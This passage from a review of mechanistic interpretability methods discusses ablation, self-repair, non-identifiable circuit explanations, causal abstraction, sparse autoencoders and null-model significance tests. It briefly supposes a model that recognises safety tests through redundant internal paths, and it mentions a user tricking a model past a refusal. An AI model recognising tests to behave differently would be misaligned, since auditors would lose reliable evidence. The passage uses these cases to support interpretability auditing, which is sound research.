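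Results also varied widely between single prompts. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50%, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit that is accurate on average can therefore be inaccurate for a particular run. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found a similar weakness in an automatically discovered circuit for the same task. Its agreement with the model was 98.7% where the model was right but only 9.3% where the model was wrong, so it would give an auditor little help in explaining the model's mistakes.

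The choice of replacement also changes what the circuit has to explain. The simplest replacement is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. Setting a head to zero deletes everything it outputs, while replacing its output with an average deletes only what varies between the sentences. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer built to report what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation correctly includes that connection in the circuit because it removes the position information, while using activations from another input correctly excludes it because that information stays the same.

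The choice of ablation method doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from its prompt to give sums that are one too high. Removing certain heads made it go back to ordinary addition every time, under each of three ablation methods.

### Association, intervention and the single case

Joshi and colleagues divide causal questions into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They use refusals of harmful requests as an example:

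- **Association:** Do certain activations tend to accompany refusals? If so, refusal is decodable.
- **Intervention:** Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses, over a set of prompts? If so, they have an effect under the conditions tested.
- **Counterfactual:** A user has tricked the model into complying with one particular prompt. Would a different activation have made it refuse?

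They hold that evidence from one level can't justify a claim at the next, and that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

In medicine, researchers can't tell what a treatment did for a particular patient. Suppose that in a trial, half of the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing for anyone, or it may cure half of the patients and stop the other half from recovering. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, and nobody can go back and treat the same patient differently. But researchers can run a network again on the same input with one change.

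Pearl's method for counterfactuals has three steps: infer the background conditions from what actually happened, change one thing, and compute the result with the background held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, activation patching performs only the second step, because researchers lack a structural model of how the hidden variables interact. For questions about activations, though, the network is such a model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat a run as a deterministic causal system in which only the prompt comes from outside. Once researchers have fixed the prompt, the weights, the numerical set-up and any random draws, there is no background left to infer. If $a$ is an activation and $a'$ an alternative value for it, then

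$$y_{a \leftarrow a'}(x_0) = M(x_0 \mid \mathrm{do}(a := a'))$$

The left side is the output the model would have given on the prompt $x_0$ if $a$ had been $a'$. The right side is the output of a re-run with $a$ set to $a'$.

So the claim "If the layer-5 activation had come from the Colosseum prompt, the model would have answered 'Rome'" is easy to check. Joshi and colleagues seem to allow such claims, since in their refusal example they accept conclusions about what an intervention would have caused "for this forward pass". Their open questions also include when patching amounts to a counterfactual.

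Joshi and colleagues' objection is much stronger for claims about concepts, such as "If the model hadn't recognised the request as harmful, it would have complied." This claim doesn't specify which activations to change. Many different edits might count as removing the recognition, and they might produce different outputs. To choose among them, researchers need an account of how the concept corresponds to activations, which is the structural model Joshi and colleagues say is missing.

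Researchers could re-run the rhyming couplet with its line-break activation replaced by one from a couplet with a different rhyme. If "rabbit" becomes less likely, the output on the original run depended on that activation. If the replacement has no effect, a different one still might, so a single negative result doesn't prove independence. Neither result shows that the model ended on "rabbit" because it had planned to, since the activation may carry information besides a plan.

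For a run that is already over, all of this also assumes that researchers can reproduce the original closely enough.

### Compensation after a removal

An output can also persist after the component that produced it is removed. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now directly affected the output, and the researchers called the eight strongest of these Backup Name Mover Heads. Four had closely resembled Name Movers before the knockout, and the other four had behaved in various ways. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same pattern for whole attention layers, and researchers now call it self-repair.

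*The Hydra Effect* asks whether the component responsible for the output is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the ones that compensate when it is removed. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which two people throw stones at a bottle. The first stone breaks the bottle and is the cause, even though the second would have broken it if the first had missed. An edited re-run correctly shows that the model would still have output "Mary" without the Name Movers. To find what produced "Mary" in the original run, researchers also have to look at what each head contributed to the score in that run.

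Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a removed one, can make an important component look unimportant. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation to be imperfect and noisy, so researchers can't simply apply a standard correction. They can look for backup heads by removing heads in combination, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone identified the backups with an AUC of 0.603 to 0.753, depending on the replacement values. Ranking them by conditional removals gave an AUC of 0.941 to 0.974.

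It's puzzling that models have backups at all, since they never lose a layer in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent backups are active all the time. They gave four models true and false statements to judge, and in each model they found one or two neurons, the "core", that accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. They then varied the core's signal gradually. For a true statement, a dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the core at its normal value, −1 gives it the value from a matching false statement, and 0 puts it halfway between. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the right verdict followed a line:

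$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the core. Suppose these are 0.5 and −2. In a normal run the component contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which counts against the right verdict. With the core's signal removed, it contributes 0.5. The contribution rises only because the component's negative response to the core is gone, but someone who compared only those two runs would think the component had started compensating for the missing signal.

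Of the 81 downstream components Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven opposed the signal. This is good evidence against a backup that switches on only in an emergency, at least for these components. But they had selected the 81 components for their association with words for true and false, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

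### Edits that disturb the rest of the network

Removing a component can also do more damage than its role would explain. In 2015 the neuroscientist Timothy Otchy and his colleagues reported that briefly silencing a brain area called Nif in zebra finches severely degraded the birds' songs. When they permanently destroyed Nif, the songs recovered within days, so the birds could sing without it. Silencing Nif had made it look essential because it disturbed a second area, which receives signals from Nif and controls song. That second area regained its normal activity some days after the lesion.

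Ablating part of a network resembles the brief silencing because the weights stay fixed, so later layers can't adjust as the finches did over several days. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suspected that later components rely on the average output of earlier ones. Researchers could imitate recovery by retraining the network without the component, but they would then learn how the network can work without it, which may differ from how it worked before.

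Mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average, can also produce unnatural values. If an activation is always 1 or −1, its average is 0, a value that later layers never normally receive. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists this among earlier objections to mean ablation, along with its unpredictable effects on performance, but still uses the method because stricter tests were much harder to satisfy. Ahmad and colleagues add that the same ordinary ablation procedure makes changes of different sizes on different prompts. They claim a straight-line response only between −1 and 1, where natural values lie, because responses level off beyond full inversion.

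Makelov and colleagues identified a subtler problem. Instead of a whole activation, researchers often patch only its component along one direction, hoping to change a single feature. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the activations on the two prompts, the patched activation is

$$x_B' = x_B + \big(v \cdot (x_A - x_B)\big)\, v$$

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but it has no effect on later layers. The second affects later layers but is always 0 in ordinary runs. So $x_A = (1, 0)$ and $x_B = (-1, 0)$. If researchers replace the component of $x_B$ along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ with that of $x_A$, the result is $(0, 1)$. The second number is now 1, so the answer may change. Any change would come through a dormant pathway that played no part in either original run, even though the patch would seem to have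 found where the model stores the location. Copying over the whole of $x_A$ would give $(1, 0)$, and the answer would stay the same.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues objected that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations that people would consider good. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Even if the definition is too broad, the two-number example shows that a changed answer doesn't establish that the model uses the direction. Researchers can guard against this mistake by also patching the whole activation and checking whether the edited values ever occur naturally.

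### Moving a head's state to another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether several kinds of evidence together are enough to give an attention head a role. The study used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families) and short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Each head or set of heads faced up to four tests:

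- **Necessity:** Does removing it damage one kind of question more than the others?
- **Decodability:** Can a probe read information about the task from its activation?
- **Reversal:** After a removal, does restoring the original activation on the same prompt repair the damage?
- **Transfer:** If researchers move the activation from an addition question to a subtraction question, does the model start adding?

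The first three tests gave encouraging results. Quirke found sets of five heads that were selectively necessary in 13 of 18 combinations of model and question type, counting factual questions as a control. Probes on the selected sets identified the question type with 76% to 93% accuracy.

Clock-time questions in Qwen were a promising case. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest effect on any other question type was 0.486, a factor of about 1.6. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it over the answer repaired 6%. One natural interpretation is that this head signals whether to add or subtract.

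Quirke then moved the head's activation from a time-addition question into a matching time-subtraction question, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But in a control where both questions asked for the same operation, the patch raised it by 1.338. Answers in the wrong format also became more likely. The head had apparently carried over much general context from the other prompt. Without the control, Quirke could have reported the increase as an addition signal.

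Eight of the representative heads and sets acted mainly while the model was processing the prompt, and all eight failed the transfer test. Some patches had almost no effect, some moved the answer in the wrong direction, and others did no better than controls.

The transfer test might be too weak to detect a real signal, so Quirke tried it on states known to carry a task. One was an average activation direction taken from worked examples. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. The same direction never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. Quirke also trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract, each from a different random start. Only one formed a compact state for the operation. In that one, the edit overrode the prompt 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. An override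 is therefore possible in principle, but Quirke has no example of one working through attention heads in a full-sized model.

The eight failures therefore have more than one possible explanation. The test may have missed a real signal, or information about the operation may be spread over several components. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, with 25 questions per type, and doesn't claim that the models lack a transferable state. A head could also have a real role without storing such a state. Quirke suggests that some of these heads help maintain the prompt's context while the model processes it, which would explain why the model depends on them and why moving their activations doesn't change the operation.

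## When several mechanisms fit the same evidence

Quirke's failed transfers are one of many interpretability results that fit more than one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence determines it uniquely. For example, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, neither number is identifiable, however precisely we measure the sum.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. It defines an interpretability task by three choices:

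- a set of questions about the network, each with a weight, such as "What would the output be without this head?";
- a class of allowed explanations, such as circuits or linear probes;
- a measure of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's.

Write $\mu(q)$ for the weight of question $q$, $q(N)$ for the network's true answer, $S_e(q)$ for the answer that explanation $e$ gives, and $D$ for the error measure. The explanation's overall error is the weighted average

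$$L(e) = \sum_q \mu(q)\, D\big(q(N),\, S_e(q)\big)$$

The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the least error, not counting differences that researchers have agreed to ignore, such as a rotation of the whole residual stream. The same network can have a unique best explanation for some tasks and not for others. Even a unique best explanation may be poor if every allowed explanation has a large error.

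### Two paths to one output

The same paper works through a very small example. An input is either on or off. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is on if A or B is on. The four allowed explanations are that A alone produces the output, that B alone does, that both do, or that neither does. To test one, researchers switch off every part it leaves out and check whether the output stays the same.

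The explanation "A alone" passes, because with B off the output still follows A, which follows the input. "B alone" passes for the same reason, and so does "both". If we prefer the smallest explanation, we can rule out "both", but we can't choose between the other two. No rule that treats A and B alike would let us choose between them, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

Asking more questions solves the problem. Suppose researchers also force A or B on or off, whatever the input. When they force B on, the real output is always on. "A alone" treats B as irrelevant and predicts that the output will follow the input, which is wrong whenever the input is off. If the input is on half the time and all the questions have equal weight, the errors are:

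| Explanation | Output only | Output, plus forcing A or B on or off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| B alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Adding questions can shrink the set of explanations with no error but never enlarge it, so asking fewer questions cannot make a task identifiable.

The example also matters for run claims. On a run where the input was on, removing A or B alone would have left the output unchanged, which anyone can confirm by measurement. Someone who counts a part as a cause only if removing it changes the output would conclude that neither part did anything, even though removing both would have turned the output off. Both signals arrive together, unlike the two stones thrown at a bottle, so the accurate report is that each was sufficient and neither was necessary.

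*Dead Salmons* calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, where the evidence is too thin for the range of explanations allowed. For example, if every rhyming line in a probe's data is about the night sky, researchers can't tell from the data whether the probe detects rhyme or the night sky. They can fix this by adding rhyming lines about something else or by allowing fewer kinds of explanation. More inputs would never help with the two paths, because A and B agree on all of them. Only an intervention can separate them. The right intervention was easy to find in a network with two parts, but self-repair suggests that language models contain many redundant paths, some of which may matter only in certain contexts. Finding interventions that separate those paths is an open problem.

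### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common such ambiguity is by training networks small enough that their possible explanations could be listed. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

They searched in two ways, starting first from circuits. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, kept the ones that computed XOR perfectly, and looked for ways to describe each neuron in them as a logic gate such as AND or OR. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions each, or about 45,500 in total.

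The other search started from algorithms and used causal abstraction. In this framework, a network implements an algorithm if each step of the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the step has the same effect as changing the part. One example is the algorithm "at least one input is on, and not both". Researchers run it on a base input with both inputs off and a source input with only the first on. They then copy the answer to "is at least one on?" from the source run into the base run. Both conditions now hold in the base run, so the algorithm's output switches on. If a neuron in the network stands for "at least one", copying its activation from the network's source run into its base run should also switch the network's output on.

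Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of all such swaps on which network and algorithm agree. For $n$ possible inputs, with base $b$, source $s$ and variable $V$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,s} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Alg}_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathrm{Net}_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. This test is much stricter than checking outputs. Even so, when Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms, they found 159 ways of placing them in the network with a perfect score, and both algorithms had at least one.

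Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit description, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to save time. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

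Listing every valid circuit is impossible for anything much bigger, but they examined the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. Those layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain even one.

These counts probably overstate the disagreement. In the detailed results Méloux and colleagues give for one XOR network, only four of 56 candidate formulas for XOR fitted, so the test rejected most of them. Two of the four, "at least one is on, and not both" and "it is not true that both are on or that neither is", use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron's high value means yes or no.

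Another neuron in that network can be described as either of two logic gates, depending on the cut-off between "off" and "on". With a cut-off of −0.003, it is on unless both inputs are on. With a cut-off of 0.321, it is on only when neither input is. Its activation must therefore be highest with no inputs on, lower with one and lowest with two, so it roughly tracks how many are on. The search found two rival descriptions because it allowed only yes-or-no variables, and a three-level signal can be split into yes and no in two ways. Allowing a three-valued variable would have given a single, better description.

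Some of the ambiguity is harder to dismiss. The value "at least one input is on" could be assigned to either of two neurons, and both assignments passed every swap. The circuit search also has a weakness, because a subnetwork that can compute XOR alone may not be the part the full network relies on. Wang and colleagues' completeness test might have ruled out many of the 85 circuits.

### When the mapping does the work

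Causal abstraction requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Most studies use linear maps, which let a variable correspond to a direction in the activations, but the definition also allows nonlinear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with arbitrarily powerful maps, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, researchers could match any network to any algorithm. With such maps, even a perfect score would not be evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

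A map can pass intervention tests by working as a lookup table. Suppose a network computes XOR, and one of its layers has a different activation for each of the four inputs. The map lists each activation next to the values that the algorithm's two intermediate variables, "at least one" and "not both", should have for that input. To change "at least one" from no to yes, researchers use the table to find an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts, and insert it. Every swap succeeds, although the logic is in the table and the network may compute XOR in some other way. Hewitt and Liang's larger probe could memorise random tags for much the same reason.

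The natural response is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. A linear map can't hold an arbitrary lookup table, so a high score is stronger evidence that the network implements the algorithm. But the result then depends on the assumption that the network encodes its variables linearly, and a low score might only mean that it encodes them another way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity without that assumption. Causal abstraction can still be useful, but a claim that a network implements an algorithm is incomplete unless it states what kind of map was allowed.

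Sparse autoencoders require a similar choice, because researchers have to decide how many features to look for. Researchers had hoped that a good autoencoder would recover a unique and complete list of basic features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by comparing autoencoders of different sizes. Larger ones had features that smaller ones lacked, so the smaller lists were incomplete. Leask and colleagues then trained further autoencoders on the features and found that the larger lists weren't more basic either, because a feature from a large autoencoder often splits into several from a small one, as "red square" might split into "red" and "square". They suggest choosing the size that suits the task or looking for basic units by other methods. A report that a model "has a feature for" something should therefore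 give the autoencoder's size.

### Two accounts of the same arithmetic

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns a task that mathematicians understand completely. Researchers trained a small network to take two rearrangements of five items and name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five items can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are only 14,400 possible pairs, and the researchers could test every one.

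Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign each rearrangement $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements. They call such an assignment a representation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

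$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $c$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. If $c$ is the right answer, everything cancels and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

The evidence for this was impressive. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrix of the combined rearrangement from the hidden layer almost exactly. Deleting the information about this matrix for the main representation raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Deleting the parts they considered noise did not increase the loss.

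Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that track which item ends up in which place. Suppose the first rearrangement moves item 5 to place $i$, and the second moves whatever is in place $j$ to place 1. Item 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when $i = j$. In an example they give, one rearrangement contributes $2i - 6$ to a neuron and the other contributes $6 - 2j$, so the neuron receives

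$$(2i - 6) + (6 - 2j) = 2(i - j)$$

This is zero exactly when item 5 ends up in place 1. Neurons in this network output positive sums unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed for the cases where $i$ is less than $j$. Both neurons output zero only if item 5 has reached place 1. Pairs like this for all 25 combinations of item and place are enough to determine the answer. The rearrangements that send a given item to a given place form a coset, and some of the network's neurons use other kinds of coset.

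Most of the evidence that the network multiplies matrices also fits the coset account. Stander and colleagues proved that counting the cosets two rearrangements share can give scores that correlate with the traces. A five-by-five grid that records which item is in which place is a matrix for the rearrangement, and the main representation is a linear transformation of that grid. Researchers could therefore calculate the matrices from the coset signals even if the network never multiplied any. As with information decoded from a language model, recovering the matrices doesn't show that the network uses them.

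Stander and colleagues intervened on 128 trained networks, but several of their tests don't distinguish between the two accounts. Swapping the left and right inputs' embeddings cut accuracy to 1%, but this would also make a network that multiplied matrices fail, because the order of multiplication matters. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. The matrix account also predicts the latter result, because two minus signs cancel in a matrix product.

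A more informative test changed every neuron to output the absolute value of its sum. The coset account predicts that this should help, because each neuron can then detect both $i > j$ and $i < j$ without a partner. Accuracy stayed at 100%, and the average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. The matrix account doesn't predict this improvement, or that almost every neuron's input takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset.

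The coset account was therefore better supported, though the two accounts may be more similar than they first seemed. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) describe a structure they call a ρ-set circuit. A ρ-set is a collection of vectors that a representation's matrices only shuffle among themselves, so it connects matrices with cosets. They also used compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network with less computation than checking every input. This leaves less room for dispute, because an explanation that omits something important usually gives a weak guarantee, whatever it correlates with.

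Stander and colleagues found it hard to be confident about which mechanism their network used, even with three advantages that researchers studying language models lack: the network was tiny, they could test it on every possible input, and they could draw on a well-developed branch of mathematics.

### Telling real rivals from rewordings

Before choosing between two explanations, it helps to know whether they differ. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the two XOR formulas with reversed labels look like a single explanation. The matrix and coset accounts differ, because cosets and representations don't match one to one.

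Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva use an approximation that compares two models without describing either one's algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they check whether a model's hidden states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If both models use the same algorithm, the two outcomes should be about equally common, which gives a score near 1. If a model's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

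They tried this on networks they had built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the networks' algorithms sorted the list and two counted its members. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

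On the indirect-object task, earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia family. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. Researchers also have to identify the circuit before they can use the method. If several circuits pass the same test, which components count as safe to alter depends on which circuit they choose.

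### What to do with the survivors

Scientists in other fields often have several theories that fit their data, and they choose by simplicity, breadth and other explanatory virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed such criteria for interpretability. *Dead Salmons* accepts them as a way to restrict the allowed explanations or to favour some over others, but they can't always narrow the options to one. They give no grounds for choosing between path A and path B, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring sparser circuits didn't single one out either. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node. Simplicity did little to settle the group dispute. The coset account gained support because it explained nearly all the evidence for its rival as well as facts the rival didn't predict, and this seems a better reason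 to prefer an explanation than its size.

Choosing between explanations that fit the same evidence matters when they predict different results from an intervention. Nobody needs to choose between Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which, as Méloux and colleagues point out, posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. "A alone" and "B alone" do make different predictions. Suppose A and B are two ways in which a model can recognise a safety test. An auditor who believed "A alone" would disable A and expect the model to stop recognising tests, but the model would still recognise them using B.

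Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a view of this kind, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Non-identifiability doesn't refute realism. In the two-path network, for example, there is a fact about how the output arises, but the output-only test is too weak to reveal it. However, a realist who claims to have found the true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others, so realism makes identifiability more important.

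When the evidence fits several explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of an arbitrary one. For the two paths, researchers could report in one sentence that either path suffices and the data fit both. Nobody could read a report with 45,000 entries, but researchers can look for what the surviving explanations have in common. In the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, the four formulas that fit could be placed in 12 ways. All 12 use the same first-layer neuron for whether both inputs are on. That claim therefore holds within the class of explanations they searched, although either of two neurons could be the one for "at least one input is on".

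## Null models, error rates and tests with known answers

A method can return an explanation even when there is nothing to explain. The best-known demonstration is *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner recorded a signal from each of 8,064 voxels (small blocks of space), and a standard analysis compared each voxel's signal while a photograph was showing with its signal during rest. The difference was significant at p < 0.001 in 16 voxels, several of which formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

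A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there is no real effect. With a cut-off of 0.001, about one test in a thousand passes by luck, so 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{8064} \approx 0.9997$$

Bennett and colleagues then corrected for the number of tests in two ways, one limiting the probability of any false positive and the other limiting the expected share of false positives among the findings. With either correction, no voxel in the salmon was significant, even at a cut-off of 0.25. In a later journal article with almost the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 (74%) had corrected for the number of tests.

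*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. They then found the directions along which these averages varied most and tested whether each one correlated with the review's sentiment. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

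### What a correction fixes

The correlations in random BERT show the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. Each correlation is weak, and the researchers ran many tests. They expect a standard correction to remove the correlations.

A correction won't remove the probe's success, because sentiment really can be decoded from a random network. Random weights still turn different words into different numbers, so the average over a sentence carries traces of its words, and a probe can learn that "terrible" tends to appear in bad reviews. More sentences would only make the result more significant. Comparing the trained network with a random one, instead of with guessing, would catch the mistake of concluding that the network had computed the sentiment.

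In their journal article, the salmon researchers warn against choosing and measuring on the same data, another error that correction does not fix. If someone picks the 50 neurons out of 10,000 that correlate best with deception and then reports their correlation from the same data, the figure will be too high, because neurons whose correlations were inflated by chance in that sample were more likely to be picked. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the neurons on half of the data and measuring them on the other half.

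### Ranking a model among randomised copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test:

1. Choose a null model, meaning a system known to lack the claimed mechanism, such as the same network with random weights.
2. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
3. Apply the method to the real model and record the score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
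4. Make $B$ copies of the null model, each with fresh random numbers, and apply the same method to each.
5. Count the copies that score at least as high as the real model and calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If the real model were one more random network, its score would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of all $B+1$ networks. It would rank first with probability $1/(B+1)$, which is the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 copies that is 1/21, or about 0.048. If even one of the 20 scores as high as the real model, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. With 100 copies the smallest p-value is about 0.0099. The false-positive rate stays under control for any $B$, so using fewer copies only reduces the test's ability to detect weaker effects.

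In step 4, "the same method" has to include any searching. A researcher who tries 12 layers and reports the best one has run 12 tests. The simplest correction divides the cut-off by 12, to 1/240, which requires at least 239 random copies. The researcher can use fewer by also taking the best layer of each random copy and ranking the real model's best score among those. That is a single test, so 20 copies are again enough.

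The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random copies in each. For sentiment, they used 1,000 film-review sentences and a trained BERT. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies, although the later layers were starting to do better than the copies. The probe's large advantage over guessing was therefore almost no evidence that BERT had computed anything. The result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment, and a larger sample might have revealed a difference between BERT and the random copies.

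Only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies on parts of speech. The other layers also hold information about parts of speech, but much of it was already available from the word embeddings.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m. This time the null kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the gap was about 25 times the typical spread of the random scores. So the trained layers do add something, but most of the location information that could be decoded from the model was already in the embeddings.

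### Choosing the null

Each kind of null tests for something different:

| Null model | What it asks |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Did training contribute anything to the score? |
| Layers random, trained embeddings kept | Do the layers add to what the embeddings already contain? |
| One block of the network random | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | Does the result depend on these particular neurons? |
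| Labels shuffled | Could the method fit labels that mean nothing? |
| Partly trained version of the model | Does the result need the finished model? |

Some null models are useless for some claims. Rotating the activations makes no difference to an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its own weights to match. Every rotated copy would score the same as the real model, so the p-value would be 1 however good the evidence. Rotation is a sensible null for the claim that one neuron detects pointy objects, since it mixes that neuron with all the others.

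Cost is rarely an excuse. Rotating activations or shuffling labels takes no retraining of the model, and neither does randomising one block.

Beating a null model rules out only that null. A trained network differs from a random one in everything it has learned, so a high rank among random copies shows that training affects the score, but not that the network plans or that a feature represents deception. A null for testing those claims should resemble the real model in everything except the mechanism in question. Aswal and colleagues came close when they compared latent reasoning models with a control that lacked only the fed-back thoughts.

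### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* used several null models. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of them. For the first version, they redrew every weight at random but kept the mean and variance of each trained matrix. For the second, they kept the trained embeddings and did the same for the other weights. The third was the model before training. In a further control, each token got a new random embedding every time it occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

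A language model scored each feature by writing a description of it and then using that description to judge which marked words really activated the feature. In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions got overlapping scores, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models, which fits other researchers' earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random single-layer networks.

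The features did differ in later layers. Those in the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. A feature that fires only on "because" is easy to describe accurately, so it deserves its high score. But the score doesn't show whether the network learned the feature in training, and researchers have often treated it as if it did.

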